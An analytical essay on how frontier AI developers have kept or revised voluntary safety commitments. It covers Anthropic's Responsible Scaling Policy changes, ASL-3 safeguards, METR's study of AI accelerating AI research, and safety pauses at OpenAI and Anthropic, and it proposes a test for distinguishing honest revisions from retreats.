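| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Perhaps | Perhaps | OpenAI paused but cited no rule | Only from OpenAI's account | A rewrite was under way |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining, November 2026 | No | No observation specified | Leaders chose to act | Barely | No rule to change |

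### The Seoul promises

Sixteen developers promised in Seoul to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Because the trigger was a date, nobody could dispute whether the condition had been met. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework. Some of them signed up only after Seoul, so the share of the original sixteen that had done so is probably below three-quarters.

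Most companies published a document as promised, but far fewer included everything they had committed to. The developers had promised to set limits on severe risk and to stop if they couldn't stay within them. Yet four of the twelve frameworks METR compared had no conditions for halting development, and SaferAI gave every company a low score for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies that published nothing faced no penalty.

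### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic had to apply a capability threshold, which is much harder to interpret than a date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use weapons of mass destruction. The policy required Anthropic either to show that a model was far enough below the threshold or to act as though the model had crossed it.

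Anthropic couldn't show this for Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Kaplan telling TIME that, according to the company's modelling, someone might be able to use the model to make something like Covid or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic hadn't proved that a novice would succeed, but it released the model under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the weights from thieves not working for a state. Anthropic expected roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on the security half.

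Anthropic's adoption of its ASL-3 safeguards is the best example so far of a capability commitment that worked. If the policy had required proof that the model was dangerous, Anthropic could have released it with the old safeguards, and the later biology trials would still not have settled whether it was dangerous. Anthropic also says the policy led it to build better filters for dangerous requests. But the company found that it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost, so the case doesn't show what it would do if keeping a promise were very expensive.

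The record also has flaws. Anthropic removed threats from sophisticated insiders from its security standard only eight days before the release. The previous wording explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the older standard in time.

Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 promise that it would define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was supposed to include specific tests that would warn of ASL-4. The 2025 policy had capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not those tests. It also left most of the safeguards for that much more expensive level to a future update, so Anthropic could activate ASL-3 without having specified them. When Obsolete asked, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a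 marked-up PDF, but not in its main list of revisions.

### From "we will pause" to "free to pause"

Anthropic replaced the whole structure in February 2026. The table compares the last version of the old policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model is in training and security isn't ready | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | No fixed duty to pause, though Anthropic remains free to |
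| A released model needs safeguards that aren't ready | Use equivalent temporary measures, or else withdraw the model | Maintain present protections and report the risk |
| Rivals go ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | Stricter measures are recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
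| AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | At least enough security to stop theft by hostile states | Security research projects, logging of AI development, alignment tests and outside review |

The old wording was less absolute than some critics suggest. The clause about pausing training covered only the ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic had since met, and a footnote contained the exception for rivals. But the default was to stop if the safeguards weren't ready, and anyone at Anthropic who wanted to continue would have had to justify it, whereas under version 3 the default is to continue. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, but a company doesn't need a policy to do that.

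Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that some of the safeguards it had in mind might be impossible for one company to achieve, citing a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". It also blamed a political climate that had turned against regulation. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

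Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also repeats another critic's point that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, this is evidence against letting companies govern themselves. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the company was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it removed the promise. It doesn't claim that money caused the change, and it accepts Kaplan's argument, made to Time, that promising to stop alone makes little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It complains that the safest promise in the industry didn't last, even though nobody had to lie.

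Competition is a good reason for an exception, but Anthropic's policy already had one. Under the 2025 footnote, Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards if a rival was passing a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Version 3.4 acknowledges that the situation Anthropic fears, in which careful developers stop and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the general rule to deal with a case that the exception largely covered. Even when using the exception, Anthropic would have had to admit publicly that a threshold was being crossed and that the overall risk was serious, a requirement worth keeping.

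In Anthropic's favour, it announced and explained the change before it had said that any model needed the next level of safeguards. But the old rules were getting close to requiring them. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached one of the thresholds, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Version 3 took effect two weeks later.

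### METR's study and the "dramatic acceleration" threshold

The most demanding threshold in the new policy concerns AI that automates research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts it as crossed if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has a definition in two parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models, in each case without significant help from AI.
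- It must be plausible that the automation of research substantially explains the doubling, so that if the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, developers ordinarily triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain, so a company that achieved that in one year would have doubled its rate of progress.

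METR's study between August and October 2026 is relevant to both parts. Its researchers held about 15 interviews with key staff and had scores for unreleased models. According to the findings Mowshowitz quotes, scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on evidence that Anthropic redacted, METR judged overall that the rate was about twice that between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

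METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the present acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess as about 80 percent. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

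Some of this evidence is weak on its own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5. Those figures came partly from informal Slack polls. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and the same caution applies here. If the company's progress only doubled, either the twelvefold estimate is much too high or most of each employee's gain did not translate into faster model development.

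Rodriguez reports a stronger objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, he finds that the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. That is a fair reply, but readers can't check the redacted evidence. Ord's figure is within METR's own range, and if he is right, Anthropic hasn't yet seen the pace of progress double.

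Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed. Her reading is reasonable, though the public figures don't establish it. The estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2, and the range around it extends well to either side. But the threshold requires only that Anthropic expect a doubling and find automation a plausible explanation. The old policy's rule for unclear results would have required Anthropic to treat a case this close as a crossing.

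Anthropic's position changed within a few months. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez writes that METR's analysis of the company's private numbers gave 1.97. On 5 November Sam McCandlish responded that he shared many of METR's conclusions. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, he promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy, along with new safety measures.

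Later accounts of Anthropic's share-sale filings differ on whether the company has crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said it now had, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, summarising a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic might soon reach the threshold and hadn't identified any current model as past it. The accounts may describe different versions of the filing. They could also both be right, because the policy lets Anthropic cross the threshold by expecting a doubling, even if no existing model has produced one.

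Very little that followed can be attributed to the threshold. Anthropic's policy doesn't require a pause. Rodriguez wants security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers, but version 3.4 of the policy only recommends something close to this for the industry as a whole. Anthropic itself mostly promises research and monitoring at this threshold, and it had already launched the security research projects by April. Rodriguez reports that the company was still evaluating the implications of crossing the threshold.

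The old policy would have required much more. Its highest research threshold also concerned a dramatic acceleration, though it measured progress somewhat differently. At that threshold, the policy required at least enough security to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights. Anthropic dropped that requirement a little over eight months before METR published its findings. METR dates the acceleration to October 2025, when the old policy was still in force. The timing of the change was very convenient for Anthropic, but it doesn't show that Anthropic saw the acceleration coming, since METR's own team hadn't expected it either.

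### Restraint without a written trigger

Companies have also held back when no written promise clearly required it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at hacking. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei counts the delay among the company's costly decisions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

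Anthropic's leaders seem to have restricted the model voluntarily. The 2025 policy listed hacking as a capability to watch but set no threshold for it, and mentioned tiered access and gradual release only as options to consider. None of the four thresholds in the current policy concerns hacking. Anyone could confirm the restriction, since the model wasn't on general sale, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything the next time a model makes a similar leap.

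OpenAI's case is more puzzling. It says that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". Its own written framework may have required this. Astra had reached the Critical level by 1 September, and the framework requires a halt at that level until the company specifies the safeguards. Yet OpenAI didn't mention the framework when it described the pause. It presented the pause as a decision it had made without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards.

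If the framework did require the pause, OpenAI missed a chance to show that it keeps its written promises even when doing so is expensive. If it didn't, OpenAI should explain how a halt for Critical models allowed their training to continue until September. The statement also leaves out how long the pause lasted and what allowed work to resume, so a rival couldn't use it as a precedent.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied in January. The delay therefore had no written trigger, and its end depends on whether he is satisfied.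 Amodei calls Anthropic's recent measures voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to make them formal over time.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. There is some evidence that the delay is real, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-sale filing of 26 October, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. METR's report came out ten days after the filing, so the delay is unlikely to have been a response to it. METR's team inside Anthropic could confirm when training starts, but only Anthropic can say when it originally planned to start.

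All three decisions are evidence that leaders will sometimes give up an advantage for safety, and a company with a strict policy but careless leaders might do worse than these companies did. But rivals and governments can't rely on such decisions, since the same companies may decide differently next year, perhaps under other leaders or when money is tighter. A written trigger would make a company's actions easier to predict, provided the company doesn't change the trigger before it is met.

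### Karnofsky's defence of drafts

In December 2024, more than a year before version 3, Karnofsky argued that people should expect these policies to change. He wanted companies to treat their commitments like new products, releasing an early version, noticing what went wrong and improving it, rather than waiting for mature risk management. Companies had openly described many of the early policies as preliminary. He thought critics should ask how often a company revised its framework, and whether it listed the important open questions and eventually resolved them, rather than complain about a lack of rigour.

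The case for letting companies revise their commitments is strong. Anthropic couldn't have known in 2023 which tests would still be informative in 2026, and some of its early rules were mistakes. A company that could never correct its promises would make very few, and keep them very vague. The basic practice of testing for dangerous abilities and adding matching safeguards spread through the industry partly because nobody had to get it right the first time.

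By Karnofsky's own measures, though, Anthropic's record is mixed. It revised its policy often, with nine versions in less than three years, but did much worse at resolving its most important open question: what safeguards a model beyond ASL-3 would need. In 2023 it promised an answer by the time it reached ASL-3. In 2025 it postponed most of the answer to a future update, and in 2026 it stopped promising to meet such a standard on its own.

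The comparison with products is also flawed. If an early product is bad, customers complain or leave, which gives the company a strong reason to fix it. But when a company weakens a safety promise, it saves money and other people bear most of the added risk. The same competition that improves products over several versions may well weaken safety promises.

The usual objection, that a promise was never a commitment if the company revises it as soon as it binds, is partly right. It is a little too strong, because the ASL-3 promise did bind Anthropic and the company mostly kept it. Some revisions also correct an error, while others avoid a burden. But a promise is meant to be relied on when it is hard to keep. People who took a job at Anthropic, or argued against stricter laws, because the company had promised to pause were relying on it to do so even when pausing was hard. If they had known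 the company might revise the promise in that case, some might have decided differently.

### Telling an honest revision from a retreat

A company's motives are hard to know, so a useful test should depend on things outsiders can check. The test should compare what the old and new rules would each require for the next model the developer expects to finish. If the new rule requires at least as much, there is no retreat. If it requires less, the developer has to pass two further checks. It should show, with evidence that an outside reviewer accepts, that the dropped requirement did little for safety. The cost of compliance and the behaviour of rivals don't count as evidence here, since neither makes a model less dangerous. The developer should also make the change before any model is close to triggering the old rule.

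Several of Anthropic's changes give different results:

| Change | Does the new rule require less? | Main reason given | How close was the old rule to applying? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months instead of three, October 2024 | Yes | Rushed tests were worse | Already in force | Mostly honest, though it came after a missed deadline |
| No promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3, October 2024 | Yes | A new structure for the levels | Seven months away | Retreat |
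| Sophisticated insiders excluded from ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Yes | Few employees could do it, and jailbreaks were likelier | Eight days away | Fails on timing, whatever the merits |
| No general promise to pause, February 2026 | Yes | Rivals might not stop, and tests were unclear | Probably months away | Retreat, but an open one |
| "Double the rate of progress" clarified, April 2026 | Under one reading | Readers found the wording unclear | Probably months away | Honest, if Anthropic always meant this |

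The April clarification is the hardest to judge. The February wording could have meant that AI doubled researchers' productivity or that it doubled the rate of progress, and Anthropic said it had meant the rate. Staff later estimated that AI had far more than doubled their own productivity, so under the productivity reading they would have reported crossing the threshold much earlier. But the rate of progress is more closely related to the danger, and a clear threshold is better than an ambiguous one. An outside reviewer could have settled the matter by checking what Anthropic's staff had written about the threshold before anyone asked what it meant.

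Withdrawing a commitment can still be the right decision. If Anthropic really would make the world more dangerous by stopping alone, it shouldn't stop alone. But it should then say plainly that it has withdrawn a promise because the consequences of keeping it were too serious, instead of presenting the change as an improved policy. Governments would learn that voluntary promises don't hold under those conditions, and employees could reconsider decisions they had based on the original promise.

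Developers could also remove much of the temptation by applying a looser rule only to models whose training begins after they publish it. A company that found its current rule too burdensome would still have to follow it for models already trained or in training. UA.News reports that Anthropic is considering another update to its policy, to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. Anthropic will easily pass the test if the update adds duties for a company that has reached dramatic acceleration, but it will have retreated again if the update raises that threshold or weakens the safeguards just as Anthropic reaches the threshold.
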